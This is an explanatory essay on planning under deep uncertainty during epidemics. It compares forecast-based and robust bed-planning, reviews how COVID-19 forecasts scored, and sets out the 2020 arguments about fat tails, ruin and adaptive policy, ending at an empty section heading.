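# Planning for plausible worst cases when a social system cannot be forecast

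## What it means to plan without a forecast

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for choices that must be made before anyone can forecast the result with confidence. Its practitioners test candidate plans against many plausible futures, bad ones included, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. Most of their work has dealt with slow problems such as climate change, water supply and transport. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments faced the same difficulty on a timescale of weeks, when they had to decide how much to rely on predictions of what the virus and the public would do next.

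Suppose a city has 100 patients in hospital with a new infection, and the council must decide this week how many beds to have ready in a month. Keeping beds ready takes nurses from other wards and makes surgeons cancel operations, even if the beds stay empty.

The council could ask for the best available estimate, hear "1,100", and prepare 1,100 beds. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND report (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), calls this approach "predict-then-act". In its full form, the analyst lists the possible outcomes, attaches a probability to each and picks the plan with the best average result. In a cruder version, which *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) calls "as-if optimization", the planner takes a single estimate and does whatever would be best if that estimate were accurate.

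A city council could plan without a forecast by starting from its possible plans and asking under what conditions each would fail. Suppose its advisers think the city might need 300, 1,100 or 6,400 hospital beds a month from now, but decline to say how likely each number is. The council compares two fixed plans with a flexible one. Under the flexible plan, it would staff 600 beds now and equip an exhibition hall that could take 2,000 more patients at short notice.

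| Plan | If the city needs 300 | If it needs 1,100 | If it needs 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 beds | 800 idle | exactly enough | 5,300 short |
| 6,400 beds | 6,100 idle | 5,300 idle | exactly enough |
| 600 beds, plus the hall | 300 idle | enough, once the hall opens | 3,800 short |

Providing 1,100 beds works perfectly if the forecast is right and very badly if the forecast is far too low. The flexible plan costs more in the middle future because the hall has to be paid for, but it avoids the worst of both mistakes. A plan is robust if it performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. The council has to decide whether a shortage of 3,800 beds is acceptable, and it may well ask for a bigger hall.

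Lempert and colleagues grant that when the assumptions of predict-then-act hold, formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent way to choose. They object to using it when those assumptions fail.

### Deep uncertainty, and Knight's older distinction

Lempert and colleagues define uncertainty as deep when analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, at least one of three things: a model of how the parts of the system interact, probabilities for the model's inputs, and a way of valuing the possible outcomes. They took the term from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and wrote the definition themselves. The city could easily lack all three. Its advisers may disagree about whether closing schools slows the infection or merely moves children's contacts elsewhere. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a new variant. A surgeon and an intensive-care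 doctor may never agree on how many postponed operations one spare bed is worth.

Writers usually trace the distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. A business that knows these odds can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. With uncertainty, we can't work out the odds this way because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to a group of similar cases.

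Knight also conceded that someone facing a single isolated decision acts the same way whether or not the odds are measurable. They form an opinion, express it as a probability and act on it. This is the basis of the standard objection to planning without a forecast, which is that people who can always produce a probability have no reason to plan as though they had none.

One good reply is that groups differ from individuals. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1951 that an individual is never completely ignorant, since everyone has some beliefs about what is likely. The members of a group that must act together have different beliefs, and may have no reason to give one member's priority. Lempert and colleagues add that people with a stake in the outcome will choose the probabilities that favour the policy they already want. Disagreement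 is therefore an important part of the 2003 definition and the main difference between it and Knight's. A lone planner with decent evidence and a settled idea of what matters has much less reason to give up on probabilities than a cabinet does.

### Why an epidemic is hard to pin down

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. While R stays fixed above 1, infections grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If a case typically infects others after *g* days, then over *t* days new infections multiply by R raised to the power *t/g*. Their doubling time is *g* × ln 2 / ln R days.

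We set *g* at five days, start with the city's 100 patients, and assume for simplicity that hospital numbers move in step with infections, although in practice they lag behind.

| R | Infections double every | Patients after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5 days | 6,400 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 days | about 1,140 |
| 1.2 | 19 days | about 300 |
| 0.9 | never; they halve every 33 days | about 53 |

The council's three futures come from this arithmetic. An adviser who underestimates R by a quarter, putting it at 1.5 instead of 2, will be wrong about the number of beds needed by a factor of more than five.

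R depends on people's behaviour and immunity as well as on the virus. It is roughly the number of contacts an infected person has each day, times the chance of passing on the infection at each contact, times the number of days the person stays infectious. Immunity lowers it. If people in the city cut their contacts by 40 per cent, R falls from 2 to 1.2 and the doubling time rises from five days to nineteen. They may do this because the government orders it, or because they have read that the city will need 6,400 beds. Publishing a forecast can therefore help make it wrong. A reassuring forecast may also lead people to have more contacts, so that the city needs more beds than predicted.

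Planners faced this problem long before 2020. In the early 1970s, *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model called World3 to argue that economic growth would outrun the Earth's resources within a century. According to Lempert and colleagues, critics replied that people who see a collapse coming change course, and that the modellers had represented this foresight far too simply. No test could settle who was right about the next hundred years. Epidemic modellers at least get new data every day, but the public's reaction is just as hard to express as an equation.

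### Forecasts, scenarios and ensembles

Much confusion in 2020 came from mixing up four kinds of statement that can all include a number of hospital beds.

Point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts are both claims about what will happen. A point forecast gives a single figure as the expected or most likely value, such as "The city will need 1,100 beds on the 30th." A probabilistic forecast attaches a probability to each part of a range, and might include the statement "There is an 80 per cent chance that the city will need between 500 and 2,500 beds."

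A scenario describes a possible future for planning, without claiming that it will happen. For example, it might assume that a more infectious variant arrives, schools stay open, and people tire of precautions. A scenario projection is the result a model gives under those assumptions, say 6,400 beds. If the city closes its schools and ends up needing 1,100 beds, that doesn't show the projection was wrong, because it applied only if schools stayed open. An unmitigated scenario, in which nobody acts to reduce the harm, is the extreme case, since someone nearly always acts.

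Lempert and colleagues reserve "scenario" for one future paired with one plan, and call the state of the world by itself a "future". Most planners use "scenario" more loosely, for the described future alone. In both usages, "plausible" is a weaker requirement than "likely". Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no information now available can refute it.

"Ensemble", meaning a collection of model runs, also has two uses. A multi-model ensemble is usually built to improve prediction. Weather forecasters, for example, apply several separately built models to the same question and pool the results, because the average is often more accurate than any one of them. An exploratory ensemble is a large set of runs, hundreds or millions, that analysts choose to span what is plausible, without claiming how likely each run is. Averaging these runs would hide the range they were chosen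 to show. The mean of 300, 1,100 and 6,400 is 2,600, a number that none of the council's advisers proposed. A plan that fails in 70 per cent of the runs does not necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of failure, because the analyst decided which runs to include.

A forecaster worries that a bad model will skew the average. For an exploratory ensemble, Lempert and colleagues think the greater danger is too little variety, so they would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters. They reason that a conclusion that holds in every member of a varied enough set should also hold in the real future. This argument depends heavily on the set being varied enough, which nobody can check in advance.

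### Where the approach came from

The mathematics of choosing without probabilities goes back to 1939, when the statistician Abraham Wald proposed that a statistician without prior probabilities should pick the option whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald defended the rule cautiously. Giocoli quotes his later remark that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to do us the most harm. Savage's 1951 review of Wald measured loss as the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances, which is now called regret. Three years later, Savage published the theory that made personal probabilities the standard account of rational choice in economics.

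Scenarios originated separately, at RAND during the Cold War, where Herman Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenerios* (2014), Kahn insisted that the stories were hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities in them. Companies later adopted the method, usually with three or four stories. Lempert and colleagues think it valuable for loosening people's expectations, but they object that any choice of a handful of futures is arbitrary and that the method gives no systematic way to compare policies.

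Cheap computing made it possible to get around the first fault. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a RAND note for the US Army, describes an imaginary combat simulation that grows to several million lines of code and at first impresses its sponsors. Then critics find unrealistic results, revisions become harder, the project collapses, and work begins on its successor. Bankes thought that real projects failed in the same way because their builders treated models as predictive when no experiment could ever confirm the predictions. The alternative was to treat each run as an experiment on a set of assumptions (if these hold, this follows) and to do many runs, with several models. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) presented the argument in the journal *Operations Research*.

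The 2003 RAND report combined these strands: Bankes's large ensemble of runs, Savage's measurement of regret, and the scenario planners' habit of confronting people with futures they would prefer to ignore. The report called the result robust decisionmaking, later known as Robust Decision Making or RDM, and applied it to the question of how to combine economic growth with care for the environment over the twenty-first century. It tested a series of candidate strategies and rejected them as the computer found futures in which each did badly. The strategy it kept sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts policy every year to reach them, unless the cost climbs too high. This strategy did well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and under four different ways of scoring success, though it still failed in some futures.

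That study was only a demonstration. RAND colleagues stood in for the interested parties, the model was simple, and the authors declined to recommend any policy based on it. It showed that analysts could carry out the procedure, but not that governments that follow it end up better off. The approach spread anyway. By 2019, less than a year before the pandemic began, it was a field with its own name, and *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) surveyed its theory and practice.

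### Two things called worst-case planning

People use "worst-case planning" for two activities that have little in common beyond the gloomy subject matter.

The first way to plan without a forecast is to pick one bad scenario and prepare for it. The council that readies 6,400 beds is doing this, and British officials do something similar when they plan against a "reasonable worst case", a challenging yet plausible version of a risk. This is close in structure to predict-then-act, because the planner still fits the plan to a single future, only a worse one than the forecaster expects. If trouble comes in another form, such as half the nurses being off sick, the beds may be of little help.

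The second is to choose a plan that is robust across many possible futures, including some very bad ones. The 6,400-bed future is then one of several tests. The plan doesn't have to pass it perfectly, but before committing, the council should know how badly the plan would fail in that future and what it would have to give up in milder futures to do better.

The two approaches lead to different spending and deserve different criticism. Suppose the infection fades and the city needs only 300 beds. The council that prepared for the single bad scenario has 6,100 idle beds and a long list of cancelled operations, while the council with the exhibition hall has 300 idle beds and has paid for some oxygen lines. If the city needs 6,400 beds instead, the first council has enough and the second has to explain a shortage of 3,800.

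## Deciding whether a forecast can be relied on

If the council could trust the forecast of 1,100 beds, it would not need the exhibition hall. Planners can sometimes trust such a figure. During the pandemic, forecasters predicted some quantities well a few weeks ahead and others badly. Millions of their forecasts have been scored, so there is now decent evidence about which quantities they could predict well.

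### Why social systems resist prediction

When cases grow exponentially, a small error in the estimated growth rate compounds. Suppose a city has 100 cases. If cases double every three days, it will have about 102,400 after 30 days, but if they double every four days, it will have about 18,100. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles every twelve days, because 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. It is 1.5 after a week, 5.7 after a month and 32 after two months, provided nothing slows the growth. By contrast, if a hospital misjudges its daily use of gloves by a third, its forecast is still off by a third two months later.

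Turning points are even harder to forecast. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could have predicted when Spain's first wave would peak. They took the standard model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die, and added a group who stay at home under lockdown. People enter this group at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, because they have essential jobs or stop obeying the rules. In the long run, lockdown multiplies the reproduction number by *p*/(*p* + *q*). The epidemic shrinks if the result is below 1, but if it is above 1, the epidemic slows for a while and then returns to exponential growth at a lower rate. The curve of cases bends either way, so officials can't tell from the bend whether the lockdown is strong enough.

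Using Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Their 95 per cent range ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Spain reached its peak around 18 April, but it had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March and the estimate assumed the earlier rules, so the peak doesn't show that 26 per cent was a bad estimate. Even after the peak, with data up to 9 May, the estimated date on which confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 varied by about three months.

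They then repeated the exercise with complete, error-free invented data, and again found widely different futures that fitted the past equally well. They object to precise forecasts but accept forecasts that give probabilities, at least over a short horizon.

Large simulations can amplify errors too. CovidSim, a program from Imperial College London that follows simulated people through homes, schools and workplaces, helped turn British policy towards suppressing the virus in March 2020. It takes 940 input values, many of them known only imprecisely. Edeling and Crommelin describe how their team later tested the code, narrowing the inputs to 60 and then to the 19 that mattered most. The team varied these within 20 per cent of their usual values and ran the program thousands of times. The relative spread in predicted deaths was roughly three times that in the inputs, so if the inputs typically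 stray 10 per cent from their averages, the predicted death toll typically strays about 30 per cent from its own.

Three inputs accounted for about half the variation: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before infected people isolate. Only the first is a property of the virus. The figure of 300 per cent depends on the scenario, and one with looser controls gave about 200 per cent. Uncertain inputs were not the only problem. Even the wide ranges from these runs matched recorded British deaths poorly, and the team had not varied the model's structure. Edeling and Crommelin credit CovidSim with showing that Britain would need several measures at once. They ask modellers to publish error bars, but don't conclude that governments should ignore models.

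People also react to the forecast, like the residents who cut their contacts after reading that their city will need 6,400 beds. Even a weak reaction can make a predicted peak date wrong. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, added a fairly weak behavioural response to a standard epidemic model and found that it delayed the peak by up to 50 per cent. They studied equations and did not measure how real people behaved.

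A model that fitted last month's data may no longer fit if the structure of the system changes, as when a new variant evades immunity or a government closes the bars. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe an example from the United States in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in a large national collection to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. Its forecasts kept rising as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. Much the same happened to another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. Anyone who gave more weight to models that had recently done well would have relied more on each of these two just as it began to fail.

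Finally, the data are late or biased. If a city's laboratories can process only 500 tests a day, reported cases level off while infections keep climbing. Ray and colleagues show that Ohio's figures as of 15 February 2021 contained a large spike in deaths, which a week later had been spread over earlier dates. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* reports that early predictions of total infections depended crucially on the last data point available before the peak.

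A government can buy better data, but Castro and colleagues' experiment with error-free data suggests that good data would not have been enough to predict the date of Spain's peak.

Social scientists who forecast public opinion have nothing as solid to work from as epidemiologists' understanding of how an infection passes from one person to another. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, ran two tournaments to forecast social trends such as political polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and the mood of social media, and gave the entrants data on past trends. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports that the social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that the historical average would continue. They also did no better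 than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Scientists did better if they had expertise in the particular subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data. A planner who needs to know how the public will feel about a second lockdown should therefore be wary of a confident expert who has no data on the first.

### How the pandemic forecasts scored

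In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week it collected forecasts from universities, companies and a few individuals, mostly for one to four weeks ahead, and combined them into an ensemble forecast. The Hub archived every forecast before anyone knew the outcome, so nobody could improve a prediction with hindsight.

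Each forecast consisted of several ranges, each with a probability. The score for a single range is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better, so both wide ranges and misses count against a forecaster. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty is ten times the distance of the miss. A forecast of 500 to 2,500 beds therefore scores 2,000 if the city needs 1,100 and 3,000 if it needs 2,600. The Hub's overall measure is a weighted average of the scores for all the ranges.

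*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of cases. Both papers compared the models with a deliberately naive baseline, which uses last week's count as its best guess for each of the next four weeks and bases its margin of error on past changes.

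| | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2020 to October 2021 | July 2020 to December 2021 |
| Models that beat the baseline at state level | 18 of 27 | 7 of 22 |
| How often the pooled forecast's 95 per cent range contained the outcome | 90 per cent of the time overall, but under 80 per cent in some fast-moving waves | under 50 per cent as the winter 2020 wave began, even one week ahead |

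For deaths, the pooled forecast had 39 per cent less error than the baseline and was the only forecast to beat it in every location. Across the teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast deaths in all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. The biggest part of that increase came from predicting too few deaths, which is the worst kind of error for a hospital planner.

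Forecasts of deaths were still useful four weeks ahead. The models became less accurate over that time, but the baseline worsened faster, so more models beat it at four weeks than at one.

Case forecasts were least reliable when planners most needed them. Most teams predicted too few cases while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. Predictions of a further increase were most common in weeks when cases were peaking. While cases were rising or falling, the baseline outscored most teams, even though its central forecast was always "no change". The other forecasters were overconfident, and Lopez and colleagues explain that the baseline scored better only because its margins of error were wider.

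The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the 95 per cent range in most places at every forecast horizon. Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised or anomalous counts to check whether faulty data explained the poor results, but their conclusions hardly changed. Behaviour may be a better explanation, since only three of the 26 models they examined assumed that social distancing and similar habits would change during the forecast period.

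Deaths were much easier to forecast than cases because, as Ray and colleagues point out, people test positive before they die, so this week's cases give warning of later deaths. Forecasters had no comparably reliable early sign of a rise in cases. But the death forecasts, though better, give a planner less warning, because the infections behind the deaths have already happened by the time the deaths are predictable.

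Later evaluations suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the outbreak itself. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, measured how regular a series of numbers is, on a scale from 0 per cent for pure noise to 100 per cent for a perfectly repeating wave. Influenza admissions in California scored from 19.5 per cent in the 2021–22 season to 41.6 per cent in 2017–18. The two seasons around the 2009 swine flu pandemic scored lower than their size would suggest. In American data from 2022 to 2024, larger populations had more regular series, and forecasts were generally better where the series was more regular. The measure is calculated from the season's data, so planners can't use it at the start of a season to decide whether to trust a forecast. The findings still give a city reason to expect worse forecasts than those for the country as a whole, and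 to be especially careful with a new disease.

Forecasters keep to short horizons. The CDC capped the Hub's main forecasts at four weeks because it wanted a minimum standard of reliability. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* states that accuracy is generally accepted to fall rapidly beyond a month. In the winter of 2024–25, forecasters in England used a 14-day horizon, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. Even then, they dropped one of their models for respiratory syncytial virus early in the season because they doubted its credibility.

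### Models that were never meant as forecasts

Many of the models that researchers offered to governments were not forecasting models. CovidSim is an agent-based model, which simulates individuals and lets an epidemic emerge from their contacts. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?*, a systematic review published in January 2026, examined 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023. Only nine aimed to forecast the epidemic under existing conditions. More than half, 294, explored what would happen if a government changed a policy or people changed their behaviour.

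Those 294 studies produced scenario projections, which need to be evaluated differently from forecasts. But a study that doesn't forecast should still give readers some evidence that its model behaves like the real world. Of the 536 studies reviewed, 354 claimed to be useful for policy or to other researchers, but only 189 reported validation, which usually meant comparing results with observed data or with another model. Only 12 described a full set of checks that the code works as intended, the model fits known data, the results hold when the inputs change, and the model agrees with evidence.

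The review could count only the checks that papers reported, and some teams surely did more. The share of studies that mentioned validation also rose, from 22 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2023. Even so, an official who receives a figure from such a model should first find out whether the modellers intended it as a forecast, and then what it has been compared with.

### What short-range forecasts are good for

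The Hub's pooled forecast of COVID-19 deaths was reliable for most of 18 months, and even its pooled forecast of cases beat the baseline on average. This record doesn't support the broad claim by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues that COVID-19 forecasting had "failed". A hospital that used the pooled death forecasts would usually have been better informed than one that assumed next month would look like last week.

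Pooling works partly because different models make different mistakes. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, give an example from Massachusetts in November 2021. Most models predicted slightly too few deaths. One predicted far too many, and its error score four weeks ahead was about six times that of the best of the three models compared. Including it still helped the pooled forecast, because it pulled the average up towards the true number. A planner who uses only the model with the best recent record loses the protection of having models' errors offset each other.

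Forecasters may also get better. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* presents a model that accounts for which variants are circulating and consistently outperformed the CDC's pooled forecast, especially three and four weeks ahead. In *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast*, Yang and Shaman (2023) produced more than 25,000 predictions of cases and deaths up to six months ahead in ten states, using methods designed to handle new variants and seasonal change. But these predictions were retrospective, and a forecaster who already knows that Omicron arrived can choose methods that cope with it, even if the model uses only earlier data. Ray and colleagues also warn that methods trained on corrected figures can have a large advantage over those that had to use the figures available at the time. Until long-range methods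 have a real-time record, a planner should give them less weight than the Hub's archived forecasts.

Cramer and colleagues list staffing and the allocation of medical supplies among the decisions that forecasts can inform. Forecasts suit these decisions well. A manager who draws up a rota, for example, needs to know about the next week or two, can correct the rota when the next forecast arrives, and loses little if a few extra nurses come in. The CDC still pools influenza forecasts from about 30 teams (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*).

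### A test for relying on a forecast

Whether to rely on a forecast depends on the decision as well as on the forecaster. Four questions settle most cases.

| Question | Rely on the forecast if | Plan for several futures if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the best plan change across the plausible range? | one plan is best throughout | different plans are best at each end |
| Does the forecast reach as far as the plan's lead time? | it is still accurate when the plan takes effect | the plan takes longer to put in place than forecasters can see ahead |
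| What is the past record on this quantity? | forecasts have beaten the naive baseline, including while numbers were rising | there is no record, or it is good only in quiet periods |
| Can the planner reverse a mistake? | yes, quickly and cheaply | no, or only after serious harm |

It makes sense to ask first whether the plan would change if the forecast were wrong, because if it wouldn't, the forecast's accuracy hardly matters. Edeling and Crommelin give the example of a limit on intensive-care beds, where a single prediction may fall safely below the limit while the uncertainty around it extends well above. If a city has 1,500 beds, a forecast of 1,100 patients suggests there are enough, but a range of 500 to 2,500 means the city could run out. When cases are rising, the planner should also test the plan against numbers well outside the published range, because the Hub's 95 per cent ranges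 so often missed the actual numbers in weeks when cases were rising.

Lead time is the time between a decision and the day it takes effect. If the council can open the exhibition hall in two weeks, a two-week forecast may be enough to decide when to open it. Training more intensive-care nurses takes many months, and no forecast in the Hub's record would justify planning for a particular number of patients that far ahead.

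The planner should judge a forecasting method by its record for the same quantity, over the same horizon and in a place of similar size. A method that predicts national deaths well may still predict next month's cases in one town badly. An average score over a whole year can also hide failures in the few weeks that mattered, so the planner should ask to see the scores from the last time numbers rose quickly. For a new disease there will be no such scores, and the planner should assume that they would have been poor.

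Preparing too much can be easier to reverse than preparing too little. If the council orders too many gowns, it can store them, but if it has too few beds, some patients may die before it can add more. Waiting for a better forecast can also be irreversible. If patient numbers double every five days, there will be 2.6 times as many patients after a week's delay.

The council shouldn't base its bed plan on the forecast of 1,100 patients, because all four criteria count against it. The best plan is different for 300, 1,100 and 6,400 patients, forecasts are useful only about a month ahead, the infection is new, and people would die in a severe bed shortage. The council can still use a one-week forecast to set next week's rota and order gloves, and correct both the week after.

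## The arguments made in 2020 for acting on worst cases

In 2020, several groups of researchers argued that governments without reliable forecasts should act before they had accurate numbers. Their reasons differed and supported different policies. Some feared an irreversible loss and wanted drastic action immediately, while others wanted plans that could change as news came in. The economist Charles Manski wanted officials to admit how little they knew and to learn by trying different policies in different places.

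### The argument from ruin

By 26 January 2020, China had restricted travel for tens of millions of people, and many other countries had already found cases. That day Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Nicholas Taleb issued a short note, *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*. It called on governments to cut travel and social contact while the properties of the virus were still unknown. The argument has five premises:

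1. Some losses are ruinous, meaning that nobody is left to recover from them.
2. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined.
3. In a world of heavy air travel, a new contagious pathogen carries such a risk for humanity as a whole.
4. Early estimates of the danger are more likely to be too low than too high.
5. Cutting travel early has a limited cost, and it helps even if the estimates are wrong.

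Norman and colleagues conclude that governments must act early and must not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to do so.

Repeated risks add up. If every outbreak had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* outbreaks would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37 per cent after 100 outbreaks and under 1 per cent after 500. But this assumes that the risk never falls. If medicine improved enough to halve it after each outbreak, the risks from all future outbreaks would add up to 2 per cent, so humanity would have at least a 98 per cent chance of surviving them all. Norman and colleagues believe, based on theoretical models, that the risk is rising because travel spreads infections faster and favours deadlier strains. Humanity has survived every past outbreak, and it recovered from the Black Death, which killed roughly a third of the people then alive.

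There were decent reasons in 2020 to expect early estimates to be too low. Deaths lag behind cases, so dividing deaths by cases understates how deadly a growing epidemic is. A few people infect very many others, and a small sample will usually miss them, which makes the average number of infections per person look too small. However, early fatality rates can also be much too high, because laboratories test the sickest people first and miss mild infections. A planner in January 2020 therefore had good reason to fear that the virus would spread faster than the data suggested, but less reason to assume that it was deadlier.

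A more modest argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. If infections double every five days, and the harm is severe and irreversible, a cheap measure taken now may be worth far more than an expensive one taken next month. Many more people could accept this argument, but it requires weighing costs, which Norman and colleagues wanted to exclude.

### Fat tails, and why the average tells a planner little

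The January note described pandemics as "fat-tailed". A distribution shows how often values of each size occur, and its tail covers the rare, very large values. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest case can outweigh most of the others combined. Adult height, by contrast, has a thin tail, so the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand barely changes the average.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC, leaving out any that killed fewer than about 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. The Black Death accounts for 39 per cent of all the deaths, and without it the average drops to 3.0 million. A planner who prepared for the average toll would have prepared for more than twice the actual toll in 64 of the epidemics and less than half of it in six.

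In Cirillo and Taleb's stricter definition, a distribution is fat-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value *x* falls roughly as *x* to the power −α. The smaller α is, the fatter the tail. Their estimate of α for epidemics is about 0.62. With that value, 24 per cent of the epidemics that exceed any large toll also exceed ten times that toll.

We can see what this does to the average by dividing the possible death tolls into bands, each ten times larger than the last. An epidemic's chance of falling in a band drops about fourfold from one band to the next, while the number of deaths rises tenfold. Each band therefore adds about 2.4 times as much to the average as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. The same happens whenever α is 1 or less. An average calculated from past data will be finite, but the next record-breaking epidemic may multiply it.

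No disease can kill more people than exist, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb account for this limit with a transformation that leaves ordinary death tolls nearly unchanged and stretches those close to the world's population towards infinity. They fit the tail on the stretched scale and convert the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gives an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. The estimate is higher because it includes disasters that are possible but haven't happened yet.

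*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) explains that uncertainty about growth can also produce a fat tail. Suppose the city's advisers think R is equally likely to be 2 or 1.2. In 30 days, the city's 100 patients become either 6,400 or 300, an average of 3,350. If the advisers instead forecast from the average of the two growth rates, they get only about 1,380. Errors in the growth rate don't cancel out, because an overestimate adds more patients to the forecast than an underestimate of the same size removes.

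In the extreme case, the growth rate *r* follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that *r* exceeds *s* is e to the power −λ*s*. The chance that the epidemic grows more than *x*-fold in time *t* is then *x* to the power −λ/*t*. This is a power law with α = λ/*t*, so the tail gets fatter as the advisers look further ahead. Real epidemics eventually run out of people to infect, which limits the tail, but they can do enormous damage before then.

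The evidence for a strict power law is weaker than the evidence that very large epidemics dominate the total. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same 72 tolls with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve. This distribution has a finite average and fitted the full set significantly better than the power law, which adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics. Corral also simulated 72 log-normal epidemics and got the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that a finite average is also within their margin of error.

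This dispute matters less to a planner than it may seem, because the average of the fitted log-normal curve exists mathematically but is still a poor number to plan for. With the values Corral reports, it is about 25 million deaths, roughly 350 times the median.

The fat tail concerns the eventual toll of a new outbreak. Next week's hospital admissions can still be predictable, and the pooled American forecasts of COVID-19 deaths did well up to four weeks ahead.

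### Plans that can change course

Specialists in deep uncertainty also told governments not to wait for better predictions, but didn't advise assuming a catastrophe. In March 2020, Robert Lempert, the lead author of the 2003 RAND report, and Jan Kwakkel discussed the pandemic in a live video session that the DMDU Society, the field's professional body, publicised. In April, Kwakkel, Patrick Steinmann, Jason Wang and George van Voorn published *Don't try to predict COVID-19. If you must, use Deep Uncertainty methods*.

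Hadjisotiriou, Marchau and colleagues later set out the reasoning in full in *Decision making under deep uncertainty for pandemic policy planning* (2023). They argue that the pandemic was a clear case of deep uncertainty, so a policy based on one prediction was likely to fail. They say governments should "prepare, monitor, and adapt" by choosing a first set of measures, deciding in advance which developments would call for a change, and having the next measures ready. They think most European and American governments instead improvised, changing policy every week or even every day with little analysis.

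They are also wary of preparing for a single worst case, because this can lead to overspending and take staff away from prevention and treatment. Their view is closer to that of the council with the exhibition hall than to that of the council with 6,400 beds.

Hadjisotiriou and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of South Korea and the United States, which found their first COVID-19 cases on the same day. South Korea set up real-time monitoring and prepared contingency plans, while the United States, in their account, relied mainly on forecasting models. By March 2023, South Korea had recorded 665 deaths per million people and the United States 3,437. But comparing two countries can't show what caused the difference. South Korea had fought an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, and American states set many of their own rules, often with little regard for any model. Hadjisotiriou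 and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no hard evidence" yet that the approach works well for pandemics.

Delay is a more serious problem. If infections double every five days, a government that takes ten days to notice a change and another ten to respond faces sixteen times as many infections by the time it acts. The approach can work only if the government has staff, tests and legal powers in place beforehand, and if its first measures slow the spread enough to give it time to respond. Norman and colleagues would add that those measures should be as strong as possible.

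### Publishing the range, and learning from variety

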